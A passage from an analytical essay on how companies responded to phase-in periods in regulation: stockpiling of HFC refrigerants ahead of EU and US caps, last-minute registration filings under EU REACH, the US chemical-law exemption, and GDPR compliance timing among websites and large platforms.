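Importers used the eight months before the rules applied to bring in more HFCs. Bulk imports rose by about 90 per cent in 2014, to 122,781 tonnes, according to the European Environment Agency's *Fluorinated greenhouse gases 2014* (2015). Production inside the EU fell, and exports rose. The amount placed on the market, as the regulation defines it, rose by 61 per cent to 272 million tonnes of CO2-equivalent. Bulk supply, which excludes gas that producers and importers still held at the end of the year, rose by about 50 per cent. Distributors and users therefore received roughly 40,000 extra tonnes, and the agency thought they had probably stored most of it.

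Stockpiling may not explain all of the increase. The European Environment Agency pointed out that the new quota system may have alerted companies that had failed to report in earlier years to their obligation, in which case the 2013 figure would be too low. It also noted that firms without a sales history would get only small quotas, so 2014 was their last chance to import as much as they liked.

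The European FluoroCarbons Technical Committee (EFCTC, 2016), the producers' trade body, warned that large stocks could undermine the EU's cuts and that much of the gas might still be available in 2016. It wanted quick checks on what companies had reported. Its members sold HFCs under the quota and competed with the stored gas, so they stood to gain from the checks, but the official import figures support its main claim.

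### What the stockpile did to prices and the cap

HFC imports fell by about 40 per cent in 2015, according to the European Environment Agency's *Fluorinated greenhouse gases 2015* (2016). They were still about 8 per cent higher than in 2013, and higher than in any year since reporting began in 2007 except 2014. Imports therefore fell only to close to their earlier level, whereas American truck sales had dropped well below normal after the 2007 smog standard.

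Under-reporting in 2013 could explain the missing slump, since the true fall would then have been larger. Companies may also have kept importing despite full warehouses to protect their future quotas. The EU planned to recalculate each company's quota from its sales from 2015 onwards, so a company that left quota unused risked a smaller one later.

Supply came closest to a slump in the strongest greenhouse gases. Cooling Post's *HFC supply within the EU drops by 29%* reported that supply of HFC-143a, an ingredient of the supermarket refrigerant R404A, fell by 46 per cent in 2015 to 18 per cent below its 2013 level. Supply of HFC-32, a much weaker greenhouse gas, was 30 per cent above its 2013 level. Some users were probably switching to weaker gases. Others may have been using stored R404A, which was the best gas to stockpile because it would have used up the most quota.

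Prices did not jump when the cap began, although many in the industry had expected them to. IIR's *EU*, a news item from the International Institute of Refrigeration, attributes this to the stockpile. The stockpile cannot be the whole reason, because the first cap was loose. A 61 per cent rise to 272 million tonnes implies sales of about 169 million in 2013, and the 2015 cap was 183 million. Firms could therefore have sold slightly more than in 2013 without any stored gas.

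The stockpiles were large compared with the 2015 cap, as the extra 103 million tonnes placed on the market in 2014 equalled more than half of it. Prices of the refrigerants with the strongest warming effect rose several-fold in 2017, shortly before the cap fell from 93 to 63 per cent of its starting level. By then many of the stocks had run down. Users who had relied on them had delayed switching to gases with a weaker warming effect and faced the shortage with old equipment.

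Sales were under the cap from the start, by 8 per cent in 2015 and 4 per cent in 2016, according to the European Environment Agency's *Fluorinated greenhouse gases 2017* (2017). These figures leave out gas from the 2014 stocks, so they overstate the cut in use. Emissions are a better measure of the rule's effect on the climate. Emissions of HFCs and related gases fell by 4 per cent in 2015, their first fall in 15 years, so buyers do not seem to have wasted the cheap gas.

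From 2017 the quota covered air conditioners and refrigerators imported already filled with HFCs, and their importers needed authorisations from firms that held quota. The European Environment Agency found that by the end of 2016 these importers had stockpiled authorisations for about two years of imports, equal to 22 per cent of the 2017 limit.

### The American phase-down

The United States gave its firms a full year's notice of its HFC limits. Congress passed the American Innovation and Manufacturing (AIM) Act on 27 December 2020, and the limits began in January 2022. They were set at 90 per cent of a historical baseline for two years and fell to 60 per cent in 2024. They will fall to 30 per cent in 2029 and 15 per cent in 2036.

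In 2021, the last year without limits, HFC imports were more than double their 2020 level, and net supply (production plus imports minus exports) was about 50 per cent higher, according to EPA (2023). Five companies accounted for about 97 per cent of the increase in imports. Stockpiling is the most likely explanation, given the timing, the small number of companies involved and one importer's admission that it was still selling off stock from before the phase-down. The surge alone does not prove it, because imports had also jumped by two thirds in 2015, years before the Act.

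From 2022, companies with allowances had to report their year-end HFC stocks. EPA's *Analysis of HFC Allocation Program Data for 2022-2025* (2026) gives the totals in million tonnes of CO2-equivalent. The last column adds each year's fall in inventory to consumption to estimate roughly how much gas reached users.

| Year | Limit | Consumption | Inventory at year end | Consumption plus gas drawn from stock |
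|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | none | 309 | – | – |
| 2021 | none | 461 | – | – |
| 2022 | 273.5 | 255.4 | 380.3 | – |
| 2023 | 273.5 | 255.3 | 348.5 | 287 |
| 2024 | 181.5 | 171.8 | 286.8 | 234 |
| 2025 (preliminary) | 181.5 | 170.1 | 278.5 | 178 |

When the limit fell by a third in 2024, the amount of gas reaching users fell by only about a fifth and stayed well above the limit. Stockpiles delayed most of the remaining cut by a year. This measure of use is rough because distributors without allowances do not report, so gas that moves into their warehouses counts as used.

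The 2021 rush also cannot account for the whole inventory. Net supply rose by 152 million tonnes from 2020 to 2021, equal to only 40 per cent of what firms held at the end of 2022. The rest was ordinary working stock or gas bought in other years, and EPA has no figures from before 2022 to separate the two.

Firms reduced their refrigerant stockpiles very little in 2025. The remaining stock would cover a year and a half at the present limit, but about three years at the limit that starts in 2029. Each step in a phase-in creates a new reason to hold gas. Allowances also expire at the end of the year, so a company with spare allowances can use them to import gas and store it. EPA notes that some of the remaining stock may also be the wrong kind for new equipment.

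A firm that exports HFCs can claim consumption allowances for that amount, even if it bought the gas before 2022, when no allowance was needed. It can therefore export a strong greenhouse gas from its old stock and use the allowances to import a larger weight of a weaker one. Among claims that gave a purchase date, EPA found that gas bought before 2022 made up 5 per cent of such exports in 2022 and 26 per cent in 2025. The amounts are still small, about 5.6 million tonnes in 2025, or 3 per cent of the year's limit.

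Stockpiling weakens a falling cap mostly in its first years and matters less over the whole phase-down. The American limits from 2022 to 2036 total about 2,075 million tonnes. Even if firms had stored every extra tonne from 2021, they would have added only about 7 per cent to that total.

### Quotas that reward past sales

Firms may import more before a cap to store gas, or to gain a larger quota if the government will allocate it by past sales. Suppose two firms normally sell 100 tonnes each, and the government will divide 120 tonnes of quota in proportion to sales in a baseline period. If both sell as usual, each gets 60 tonnes. If one sells 150 tonnes in the baseline period, even at a loss, it gets 72 and its rival gets 48. If both sell 150, each still gets 60, and both have lost money on extra sales they made only to defend their share.

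Regulators can keep firms from inflating their baselines by using years that are already over when firms learn of the rule. The Montreal Protocol did this for rich countries by choosing 1986. The EU based its first HFC quotas on 2009 to 2012, so the European rush of 2014 could not have been an attempt by established importers to gain more quota. Stockpiling alone can therefore nearly double imports, so the American surge of 2021 is weak evidence that firms were trying to raise their baselines.

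Congress had based the national baseline mainly on the years 2011 to 2013, so later imports could not raise it, but it left EPA to divide the allowances among companies. EPA wrote that some firms had probably imported more than they needed in the hope that it would again use company records to do this, as it had for CFCs. EPA then used each company's three highest years between 2011 and 2019 and left out 2020 and 2021.

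IGas, an importer that serves owners of existing equipment, challenged the choice of years in court. It argued in its brief that the record did not support EPA's claim of stockpiling in 2020, and that firms could have stockpiled long before Congress showed any interest. Net supply was slightly lower in 2020 than in 2019, which supports IGas's first argument. But the pandemic depressed trade, so some firms may have stockpiled while others cut back.

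The court did not settle that question. Pan, writing for the appeals court in August 2025, upheld the rule because the pandemic had made 2020 unusual and changing the baseline would disrupt the market. Two trade associations had joined the case on EPA's side. One, the Alliance for Responsible Atmospheric Policy, is the renamed lobby that once fought limits on CFCs. The rule still stands, and in June 2026 the Supreme Court declined to hear another company's challenge to it, according to the Climate Litigation Database's entry for *IGas Holdings, Inc. v. EPA*.

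The Kigali Amendment of 2016 added HFCs to the Montreal Protocol. It based rich countries' baselines mainly on 2011 to 2013, but those of China and most developing countries on 2020 to 2022, which was still in the future when governments signed. Consumption in these developing countries may not exceed the baseline from 2024, and the limit then falls in steps to 20 per cent of it in 2045. An extra tonne sold in one of the three baseline years raises the baseline by a third of a tonne, which allows about 5.5 tonnes of additional sales in total from 2024 to 2044.

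The amendment also adds a fixed amount to each baseline, based on the country's past use of an older family of refrigerants. This makes baselines bigger without reducing the reward for an extra tonne. The original treaty handled the problem better. It also based developing countries' CFC baselines on future years, 1995 to 1997, but capped them at 0.3 kilograms a person.

Chinese producers largely behaved as expected, building new plants and selling common refrigerants close to or below cost between 2020 and 2022. The Chinese trade press described a fight for quota, and prices recovered when the government issued company quotas for 2024. A glut alone could also have caused the losses, but a firm that expects only a glut has little reason to keep adding plants. In poorer countries, the pandemic reduced imports during the baseline years, and Cuba and some others complained that their limits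 were too low as a result.

India and the Gulf states have a later baseline period, 2024 to 2026, which closes at the end of this month. EPA reports that the United Arab Emirates began making HFC-32 in 2024 and that India's HFC production has kept growing since 2022. The Emirates' share of American HFC imports rose from zero in 2022 to 27 per cent in 2025. American duties on Chinese HFCs explain part of that rise, so it is too early to tell how much of the new output was meant to raise the baselines.

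## Chemicals: staggered registration deadlines in Europe and the United States

Refrigerant producers had to sell less at each step of their schedule, but laws on industrial chemicals mostly let firms sell as much as before if they can show what a substance does to people and the environment. It is harder to decide how to treat the tens of thousands of substances that firms already sell and have barely tested. In 1976 the United States exempted them, with no end date. In 2006 the European Union gave firms about eleven years to document theirs or stop selling them.

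### Registration under REACH

The EU adopted REACH (Registration, Evaluation, Authorisation and Restriction of Chemicals) in December 2006. A company that makes or imports at least a tonne of a substance a year must register it with the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) by submitting a dossier on the substance's properties, uses and safe handling. The company may not sell the substance without registering it, a rule known as "no data, no market". The data requirements increase at 10, 100 and 1,000 tonnes a year.

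New substances needed a registration from June 2008. Substances already on the market had one of three later deadlines. The first, 30 November 2010, covered anything a company made or imported above 1,000 tonnes a year. It also covered smaller amounts of the most hazardous substances, such as those that cause cancer, as Agence Europe reported in *First phase of REACH a definite success*. Substances between 100 and 1,000 tonnes followed on 31 May 2013, and those between 1 and 100 tonnes on 31 May 2018. The law counts tonnes per company, so the same chemical could have different deadlines for different companies.

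To get the later dates, a company had to pre-register each substance between June and December 2008. Otherwise it had to stop making or importing the substance until it had submitted a full dossier and paid the fee, according to the European Rubber Journal's *ECHA publishes list of pre-registered substances* (2008).

Pre-registration was free and delayed registration deadlines by up to ten years, so companies claimed far more than they needed, much as HFC importers did when they expected quotas to be based on past sales. ECHA's list grew from 37,768 substances on 1 October to about 150,000, from 65,000 companies, when the window closed two months later, ECHA reported in *List of pre-registered substances published* (2008). The companies submitted about 2.75 million pre-registrations. ECHA had earlier put the count at 2.6 million, more than 20 times what it expected, in *List of pre-registered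 substances to be published by 1 January* (2008). BASF, with about 8,000 products, submitted around 40,000, according to Chemistry World. Two companies pre-registered the EU's entire inventory of existing chemicals, Cosmetics & Toiletries reported, and ECHA then asked companies to limit bulk files to 10,000 substances.

Only about one in seven pre-registered substances reached registration. By June 2018 companies had registered 21,550 substances, compared with the 30,000 that ECHA projected before the scheme began, according to ICIS's *Fewer chemicals registered than expected in EU as Reach passes final milestone* (2018). They had filed 88,300 dossiers, close to the predicted 90,000, which meant more dossiers per substance than forecast.

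### When the files arrived

Companies could register from June 2008 onwards, whichever deadline applied to them. Most waited until it was close.

| Deadline | Time since registration opened | Files | Share that came late |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2010 | 2.5 years | 20,723 | 74 per cent in the last two months |
| May 2013 | 5 years | 9,030 | 67 per cent in the last five months |
| May 2018 | 10 years | 33,363 | 63 per cent in the last seven months |

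The 2010 figures come from a notice by ECHA (2011), and those for 2013 from ECHA's *General Report 2013* (2014). The 2018 total comes from ECHA's *REACH 2018 registration statistics* (2018), and the share is calculated from the 12,280 files received by early November 2017, a count given in ECHA's *Preparations for the 2018 REACH Registration deadline* (2017). The late period differs in length from row to row because ECHA published its counts at different points. Even so, the counts show fairly clearly that many files arrived late. Firms submitted nearly two thirds of the files for the May 2018 deadline in the last seven months, which were about 6 per cent of the time available.

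Pre-registrations had also come late, with half arriving in the last three weeks of a six-month window. In 2018, ECHA tried to encourage early filing by promising an answer within three weeks to anyone who submitted before April, but it still expected the biggest peak just before the deadline.

ECHA told the Chemical Industry Journal that in mid-2017 dossiers for 10 to 100 tonnes were arriving as predicted, while those for 1 to 10 tonnes lagged. ECHA guessed that companies above 10 tonnes began early because they also had to write a chemical safety report. If that is right, when firms started depended more on the amount of work than on the time they had.

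### Complete files with gaps in them

ECHA first checks that each dossier contains every required part. It accepted 97 per cent of the 2010 dossiers by March 2011, 99 per cent of the 2013 dossiers by September 2013, and 97 per cent of the 2018 dossiers by the end of August 2018. It rejected about 1 per cent of the 2018 dossiers and allowed more time for 477 others because some of their information was not ready.

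A dossier can pass this check and still lack important data. Germany's environment agency screened 1,932 dossiers for substances above 1,000 tonnes, judged 58 per cent of them deficient and could not reach a firm verdict on the rest. ECHA's closer checks in 2013 led it to request more information in 61 per cent of cases, according to its *Evaluation report 2013*. Its *General Report 2018* (2019) records nearly 200 checks on substances of potential concern in 2018, more than three quarters of which found gaps. ECHA mostly picks dossiers that look suspect, so the average dossier is probably better than these figures suggest.

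The law allows some gaps in the dossiers. Before running certain expensive animal tests, a company must send ECHA a proposal and wait for approval, so a complete dossier can contain a plan for a test instead of a result. The dossiers for 2013 contained 563 proposals for animal tests, according to ECHA's *REACH 2013* (2013).

Firms also spent much less on testing than officials had forecast. For the 2013 deadline, they spent about €34,000 per substance on tests and information, against a forecast of €135,000. Preparing the dossiers and dealing with other registrants cost about €83,000, against a forecast of €38,000. These estimates are from the European Commission's *Monitoring the Impacts of REACH on Innovation, Competitiveness and SMEs* (2015), for which consultants surveyed several hundred firms. The figures are rough because only 86 firms gave enough detail to estimate costs. The consultants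 suggested that firms may have owned more old test results than expected, or may have left gaps in their dossiers. Only the second explanation had supporting evidence, from the German screening.

The deadlines reliably led companies to submit dossiers, but getting good data took further pressure. In 2018, 70 per cent of companies that received a formal demand from ECHA supplied the information it requested, and national authorities had to pursue some of the others.

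### Who pays for the tests

Companies that register the same substance must share animal test data and file jointly. One of them, the lead registrant, submits the common data, and the others buy a "letter of access" to it and add their own details. This is meant to avoid repeating animal tests and to spread the cost, but it also gives each company a reason to wait for the others.

Suppose the studies for a low-volume substance cost €70,000, and each of its three makers expects to earn €30,000 from it over the next few years. A maker that registers alone loses €40,000. If all three register, each pays about €23,000 and gains about €7,000. So each should register only if it expects the other two to. Ten years of notice doesn't help a maker predict what the others will do, because none of them has to commit until the end.

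The large number of pre-registrations made it harder still, because nobody could tell which companies in a group meant to register. One large manufacturer told the European Commission's consultants that it had 45 substances to register by 2018 and had written to all the other companies in the groups concerned. Fewer than 2 per cent said they might register too. The manufacturer estimated that most studies would cost about €70,000 for a dossier at 1 to 10 tonnes and €250,000 at 10 to 100 tonnes, and feared it would have to pay the full amount itself.

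Delay by one company also held up others. In 2013 the average lead registrant had 2.9 partners, who could not file before it did. ECHA's director, Geert Dancet, said in the press release *2923 more chemicals registered by industry under REACH* that many lead registrants had filed in the final days and put their partners under needless pressure. ECHA had to settle only 18 data-sharing disputes in 2013 but handled 313 in 2018, when many more small firms were involved.

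### Staying under a threshold or dropping the substance

Because both the data requirements and the deadline depended on a company's own tonnage, a company could save money by selling less. One small manufacturer kept two products below 100 tonnes a year to put off registration until 2018. It gave up 20 to 50 per cent of its volume on those products and an estimated 2 to 3 per cent of its total turnover. Registration would have cost it several years of profit on them. Another manufacturer split its production and imports between two legal entities. Two entities selling 90 tonnes each, for example, would put 180 tonnes on the market while both staying below the 100-tonne threshold, so splitting delays the submission of data without reducing anyone's exposure.

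In a telephone survey of 123 firms, 9 per cent said they had mainly responded to registration costs by cutting output to fall into a lower band or avoid registration. Another 14 per cent had dropped products that were no longer profitable, and 8 per cent had given up a substance because of its hazards. About half had absorbed the cost.

The same conduct appears when the registrations firms announced are compared with those they made. Before the 2013 deadline, firms told ECHA they intended to register 3,103 substances, but they did not register 933 of these. The most common reason lead registrants gave was postponement to 2018, ahead of registering under a different chemical name or ending supply. Firms also registered 828 substances they had not announced.

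The 2018 deadline was the last, so firms then had to register a substance, cut its volume below one tonne or stop supplying it. One manufacturer planned to withdraw 32 of its remaining 78 substances and to make some of them outside Europe. In late 2017 ECHA warned that the cuts to firms' portfolios "might be going quite far". It had prepared for up to 60,000 files and received 33,363 by the deadline. In November 2017 the total had been 13 per cent ahead of ECHA's forecast for that date, so the whole shortfall arose after that. Small and medium-sized firms accounted for 16 per cent of the completed registrations, whereas ECHA had expected them to make up as many as 40 per cent of registrants.

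Withdrawals explain part of that shortfall. Some small firms may not have known they had to register, a concern their trade association had raised repeatedly, according to the Food Packaging Forum. ECHA was also still using a forecasting model from 2006. Some of the lost substances were at the end of their commercial life, and one medium-sized firm expected to drop 60 of its 150 dyes without much loss. ECHA said in 2019 that it had received no reports of market disruption, which suggests that customers found other suppliers or other chemicals.

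### Sunset dates

Registration lets a company go on selling a hazardous substance once it has documented the hazard. For the worst substances, REACH has a separate procedure, authorisation. Officials first put a substance on a candidate list of "substances of very high concern", because it causes cancer, for instance, or builds up in living things. Users then know that a ban may come, but the listing itself does not ban anything. The European Commission later moves some of these substances to the authorisation list and sets a sunset date for each, after which nobody may use the substance without permission. It also sets an application deadline at least 18 months before the sunset date. A firm that applies in time may keep using the substance while the Commission decides.

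Applications for authorisation cluster around the deadline. Of the 126 that ECHA received from 2012 to 2018, 77 came in 2016, the year of the deadline for several substances, including chromium trioxide, which manufacturers use in metal plating. An application cost about €230,000 in the early years, so a firm with a workable substitute had good reason not to apply. By 2015 the authorisation list held 31 substances, and nobody had applied for about half of them.

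That could mean that users had switched, but they could also have moved abroad or stopped years before. Among the firms that the consultants questioned in 2015, some said they had found substitutes with no loss, and one had reformulated with more expensive materials. One had stopped using HBCDD, a flame retardant in polystyrene foam. Another had begun to phase out candidate-list substances early, because suppliers had warned that they might stop selling any that the Commission moved to the authorisation list. Others reported that some large companies had announced they would not apply for permission and would in some cases move production out of Europe.

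The consultants based these accounts on replies from only 31 firms and presented them as illustrations. ECHA's *Impacts of REACH restriction and authorisation on substitution in the EU* also relies on case studies and the views of affected companies. Studies of this kind can show that firms replaced listed substances and what stood in their way, but not how many would have done so without the list, because they didn't compare listed substances with similar unlisted ones. The early phase-outs are still good evidence that the candidate list changes firms' behaviour years before any ban, because the firms gave the listing as one of their reasons.

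A replacement can be as harmful as the original. ECHA now assesses related substances in groups. Some of the substances it has recommended for the authorisation list could otherwise have replaced ones already listed.

### America's permanent exemption

The US Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 required EPA to list the chemicals already in commerce. Firms could keep making the roughly 62,000 listed chemicals without testing them. This exemption had no end date, whereas the EU AI Act later exempted older general-purpose models for two years. A firm that wanted to make an unlisted chemical had to notify EPA 90 days ahead, so that EPA could restrict it.

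Before EPA could order tests on a listed chemical, it generally had to show that the chemical might pose an unreasonable risk, which was hard to do without tests. The Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, reported in 2005 that EPA had required testing for fewer than 200 of the 62,000. Firms had little reason to test on their own, since they could sell a chemical without a reassuring result and had to report a worrying one to EPA, which could lead to a restriction. Kaplow's argument that expected relief discourages firms from looking for hazards fits this case well.

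The exemption also protected old chemicals from newer rivals, whose makers faced a review, a delay and perhaps conditions on use. PFOA, long used in making non-stick coatings, was on the list, and EPA relied on a voluntary programme from 2006 to phase it out. When DuPont introduced a replacement, GenX, EPA required the company to capture or destroy 99 per cent of its emissions. EPA later found GenX harmful at very low doses, so a newer chemical is not necessarily safer.

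How much exempting existing chemicals discouraged new ones depends on what the law required for new ones. American law required a notice but no test results, and only about 15 per cent of notices contained any health or safety tests. Europe's law before REACH also exempted substances on the market by September 1981, but it required tests on new ones from 10 kilograms a year. Firms introduced about 2,700 new substances there in the twenty years to 2001, or about 135 a year. In the United States, the list of chemicals grew by about 20,000 between 1979 and 2005, or nearly 800 a year.

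The comparison is loose because the American list counts polymers and the European one mostly did not. But a gap that wide suggests that the cost of testing new chemicals mattered a great deal, in addition to the exemption for old ones. The European Commission blamed the old law for holding back innovation, and this was one of the reasons for REACH.

REACH removed the unequal treatment by holding old and new substances to the same requirements and raising the registration threshold for new ones to one tonne. Even so, nearly half of the firms in one of the 2015 surveys had moved research staff or money to compliance, and about a third said new products took longer to reach the market.

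### The 2016 reform

EPA's best-known attempt to ban an exempt chemical was its 1989 ban on most asbestos products, which followed ten years of work. Two years later, a federal appeals court overturned most of the ban because EPA had not shown that it had chosen the least burdensome option. EPA banned no other existing chemical under that part of the law for the next 25 years. States began to pass their own restrictions, and manufacturers, who had long been content with the 1976 law, came to want a single national system that customers would trust, rather than a different rule in each state.

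Congress rewrote the law in June 2016 with support from both parties. EPA no longer has to choose the least burdensome option, and it can order tests without first showing a risk. It must reach a decision on each new chemical before anyone may make it. It must also keep at least 20 high-priority existing chemicals under evaluation at any time and finish each evaluation within about three years.

Under the reform, EPA also asked firms which listed chemicals they had made or imported in the previous ten years. Of the roughly 86,000 chemicals on the list, it found that about 40,700 were in use. In 2018 Hannu Braunschweiler of ECHA had said in workshop slides titled *Registration post 2018* that the number of substances registered in Europe was similar to the number on the American market. The American figure turned out to be almost twice as large, though it includes polymers and chemicals sold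 in quantities below a tonne, which REACH leaves out.

The new American deadlines bind EPA, whereas the European ones bind companies. A European company that misses its deadline loses the right to sell the chemical, but when EPA misses one, the chemical stays on sale and its maker loses nothing. In 2023 the Government Accountability Office reported that EPA had missed most of its deadlines under the new law. EPA would need about 6,000 years to evaluate all the chemicals in use at a rate of 20 every three years, although it can set aside those that look harmless.

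### Did firms need eleven years?

Industry argues that a long phase-in is needed because laboratories and consultants have limited capacity, companies need time to find partners, and small firms need the most time. Spreading the work had benefits. Dancet judged the 2013 dossiers better than those of 2010 in the areas where ECHA had given targeted guidance. The 2013 round cost about €459 million in total, within what officials had predicted.

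Very little safety data was produced when there was no deadline. In 1998, more than twenty years after the American law was passed, EPA reviewed the chemicals that firms made or imported in the largest quantities. It found a full set of basic safety tests for 7 per cent of them and no basic tests for 43 per cent. In Europe's programme before REACH, governments selected 141 substances for assessment from 1993 onwards and had finished only a few by 2001. Under REACH, companies registered about 3,500 existing substances in the first two and a half years.

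A deadline that is repeatedly postponed has much the same effect as no deadline. When Britain left the EU, it required companies to re-register about 20,000 substances already registered under REACH. The first deadline was October 2023, but the government postponed it. In the *Summary of responses and government response* (2026), the environment department, Defra, announced lighter data requirements. The original requirements might have cost industry about £2 billion. Defra also acknowledged that the delay had caused uncertainty. Companies that waited will pay less, while any that bought access to the full data early have paid for some data they no longer need to submit.

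Small firms had bigger problems than lack of time. ECHA found that the price of a letter of access was one of their main obstacles, and a later deadline does not lower it. The Rose Sheet's *Never Mind IUCLID* reported that, according to an ECHA-commissioned study, small firms were considering cutting their product ranges and output to avoid registering. Rules on sharing costs fairly would have helped them more than a later deadline. ECHA gave case-by-case extensions to companies whose test results were not ready. In August 2018, 477 files were still open under that arrangement, 1.4 per cent of the total, and everyone else had to meet the deadline.

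The weakest part of the schedule was how it allotted time. Makers of high-tonnage chemicals had two and a half years to register, while makers of low-tonnage chemicals had ten, even though they needed the least data. Starting with the largest and most hazardous substances made sense because they expose the most people. But low-tonnage makers did most of their filing in the last few months, so a deadline several years earlier would probably have produced much the same dossiers. The most likely drawback would have been a heavier load on laboratories and on ECHA, which had to hire temporary staff even for the smaller number of files it received.

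## Privacy law: the waiting periods in Europe and California

REACH required companies to submit a file, so ECHA could track how many arrived and when. Privacy laws mostly require firms to change how they collect, share and delete personal information, which outsiders see little of. Researchers have therefore measured what they can see, such as the wording of privacy policies, the tracking software on websites and the number of apps on sale.

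The EU adopted its General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) in April 2016 and began applying it on 25 May 2018. It covers any organisation that offers services to people in the EU, wherever the organisation is based. A firm needs a legal ground, such as consent, to use someone's data, and must explain what it does with the data. People can ask for a copy of their data and sometimes for its deletion. Fines can reach €20 million or 4 per cent of a firm's worldwide annual revenue, whichever is greater.

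Firms had nothing to gain by gathering data early, because the GDPR also covered data they already held, and consent given before May 2018 counted only if it met the new standard. A marketing company could not stockpile old consents the way importers had stockpiled refrigerant gas. In the weeks before the GDPR began to apply, many firms instead emailed their customers to ask for consent again.

### When websites changed

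Degeling, Utz and colleagues (2018), in *We Value Your Privacy ... Now Take Some Cookies*, followed the 500 most popular websites in each of the 28 EU member states, 6,759 sites in all, from January to October 2018. They used the Internet Archive's copies of privacy policies for the two years before that. Half of the sites updated their policies in the month before 25 May, a month that made up about 4 per cent of the transition period. More than 60 per cent had made no change in 2016 or 2017, and 15 per cent made none after the EU adopted the law. Another 118 sites, whose policies dated from early 2016 or before, updated them in the month after 25 May.

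The figures for 2016 and 2017 are less reliable than those for 2018 because they are based on roughly 800 archived sites a year, compared with more than 6,000 for May 2018.

Between January and the end of May, the share of sites with a privacy policy rose from 79.6 to 84.5 per cent. The share with a cookie notice, a banner about the small files that sites store on a visitor's device, rose from 46.1 to 62.1 per cent. Each share then rose only about one more percentage point by the autumn. Of the 1,281 sites that had no policy in January, 931 still had none at the end of May.

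Part of the rush to add cookie notices was late compliance with an older law. An EU directive had required websites to get consent for most cookies since 2009, but many ignored it until a law with much larger fines was about to apply. The length of the notice period is unlikely to explain those sites' delay.

The sites changed what they told visitors much more than how they handled visitors' data. They used an average of 3.5 tracking services in January and about the same number in June. Degeling and colleagues found only 37 sites that waited for explicit consent before tracking anyone. Many banners offered only an "OK" button, or no choice.

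A firm that published a privacy policy in May 2018 may have started work much earlier. The policy describes how the firm handles data at the time of publication, so a company that had spent two years reorganising its databases might still publish on the last day. The average policy grew from 2,145 words in March 2016 to 3,044 in March 2018 and 3,603 in late May, so about three fifths of the growth came before the last two months. This suggests that some firms had started much earlier, but it is weak evidence because each average covers a different set of sites.

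### What firms reported about their readiness

Surveys can measure compliance work that does not show on a firm's website. The British government asked 1,519 businesses about the GDPR for its *Cyber Security Breaches Survey 2018* (DCMS, 2018). The interviews took place between October and December 2017, when about three quarters of the transition period had passed. Of the businesses surveyed, 38 per cent had heard of the law, and 27 per cent of those, or about one business in ten overall, had made changes because of it.

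Among firms with at least 250 employees, 80 per cent had heard of the GDPR, compared with 31 per cent of firms with fewer than ten. About 44 per cent of all the large firms had made changes, or 55 per cent of those that had heard of it. Finance and insurance firms were the most aware and the most likely to have acted. Some small firms may have needed to do little, since they held few records and Britain already had a data protection law, but those that had not heard of the GDPR could not have judged this for themselves.

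In spring 2018 the Ponemon Institute surveyed 1,003 people at companies in the United States and Europe. The law firm McDermott Will & Emery paid for the survey and described the results for IAPP, the professional association for privacy staff. The firm sells privacy advice, so it has some interest in showing that companies need it. About 52 per cent of the companies expected to comply with the GDPR by 25 May, 40 per cent expected to comply later and 8 per cent did not know. Their average compliance budget was $13 million a year, so these were mostly large companies. Those with 5,000 to 25,000 employees reported being readier than smaller or larger ones.

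MarTech's *Are most companies ready for GDPR?* (2018) compared four surveys published in the same week and found that their results disagreed. It reported Ponemon's result as 60 per cent of companies being ready, but that figure combines companies that expected to comply with those that did not know whether they would.

A year after the GDPR began to apply, many firms were still not fully compliant. IAPP's *Only 9% of Privacy Pros Report Full Compliance with GDPR, Research Finds* (2019) covered 370 privacy professionals in Europe and the United States. More than half of those responsible for the GDPR rated their firms as moderately compliant at best. The respondents worked at firms large enough to employ privacy staff, so firms in general were probably further behind.

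### Moving 1.5 billion users to American terms

Before May 2018, Facebook users outside the United States and Canada had a contract with the company's Irish subsidiary. The GDPR would have covered all of them, nearly 1.9 billion people, because it applies to data handled by a business established in the EU even when the person lives elsewhere. In April, Facebook confirmed that it would keep only its European users with the Irish company and move the other 1.5 billion, in Africa, Asia, Australia and Latin America, to contracts with the American parent the following month. Reuters broke the news, and the Irish Times covered it in *Facebook to put 1.5bn users out of reach of new EU GDPR*.

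Facebook said that EU law required specific legal wording in its privacy notices and that it would apply the same protections everywhere. But the users it moved lost the right to complain to the Irish regulator or sue in Irish courts. The move cut the number of people whose treatment could lead to a fine from about 1.9 billion to about 370 million, though it did not lower the largest possible fine, which depends on worldwide revenue.

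LinkedIn made the same change on 8 May. That month its owner, Microsoft, announced that it would extend the GDPR's main rights to consumers worldwide. Like Facebook, Microsoft could offer the rights as a company policy that it could later change, while keeping LinkedIn's other users outside European regulators' jurisdiction.

An online service can change which subsidiary signs the contract, so neither company had to close an office or stop serving any customers. A chemical maker that wants to escape REACH must move a plant or give up European sales. Some smaller businesses did give up European customers. On 25 May several American newspapers, including the *Los Angeles Times*, blocked readers in the EU.

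### What websites dropped, and when

Websites use outside vendors to sell advertising space, count visitors and play videos, and these vendors often receive personal data. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022), in *Privacy & market concentration*, scanned more than 27,000 popular sites 14 times in 2018, connecting as if from France. The average site used 14.5 vendors on 23 and 24 May and 12.4 a week after the GDPR began to apply on 25 May, a fall of about 15 per cent. Three quarters of the fall had happened by the second scan, on 25 to 28 May. By the end of the year the number had returned to its earlier level.

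Johnson and colleagues conclude that most sites waited until the last minute. They had only one scan from before the date, so they relied on other data to check whether sites had dropped vendors earlier. Those data showed vendor use rising or steady before May, and 6 per cent growth over the preceding year. If some sites did cut early, the 14.5 from the first scan was too low a baseline and the true effect was larger than 15 per cent.

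Degeling and colleagues found no significant change in tracking, which seems to conflict with this. They compared January with June, so vendor use that grew during the spring, fell in late May and began to recover in June could look flat in their data. They also looked at fewer sites, and they counted only services that an ad blocker would stop, which probably matters too.

Vendors of advertising services lost the most, 24 per cent in the first week, and were still 6 per cent down in December. Sites mostly kept the largest vendors, so Google and Facebook gained share in the short run. Sites with a small share of European visitors made the deepest cuts. Johnson and colleagues suggest that the fines explain this, because such a site risked a percentage of its whole revenue to keep a little advertising income.

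The recovery is harder to explain. Vendor use had been growing for years, so some of the recovery would have happened anyway. But regulators issued no fines in this industry until December 2020, when France fined Google €100 million and Amazon €35 million over cookies. A site that had dropped vendors in May 2018 could see within months that its competitors had kept theirs and had not been fined. I find the lack of fines the most convincing explanation for the second half of 2018, although Johnson and colleagues had no comparison group to test it with.

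### Did the law kill a third of apps?

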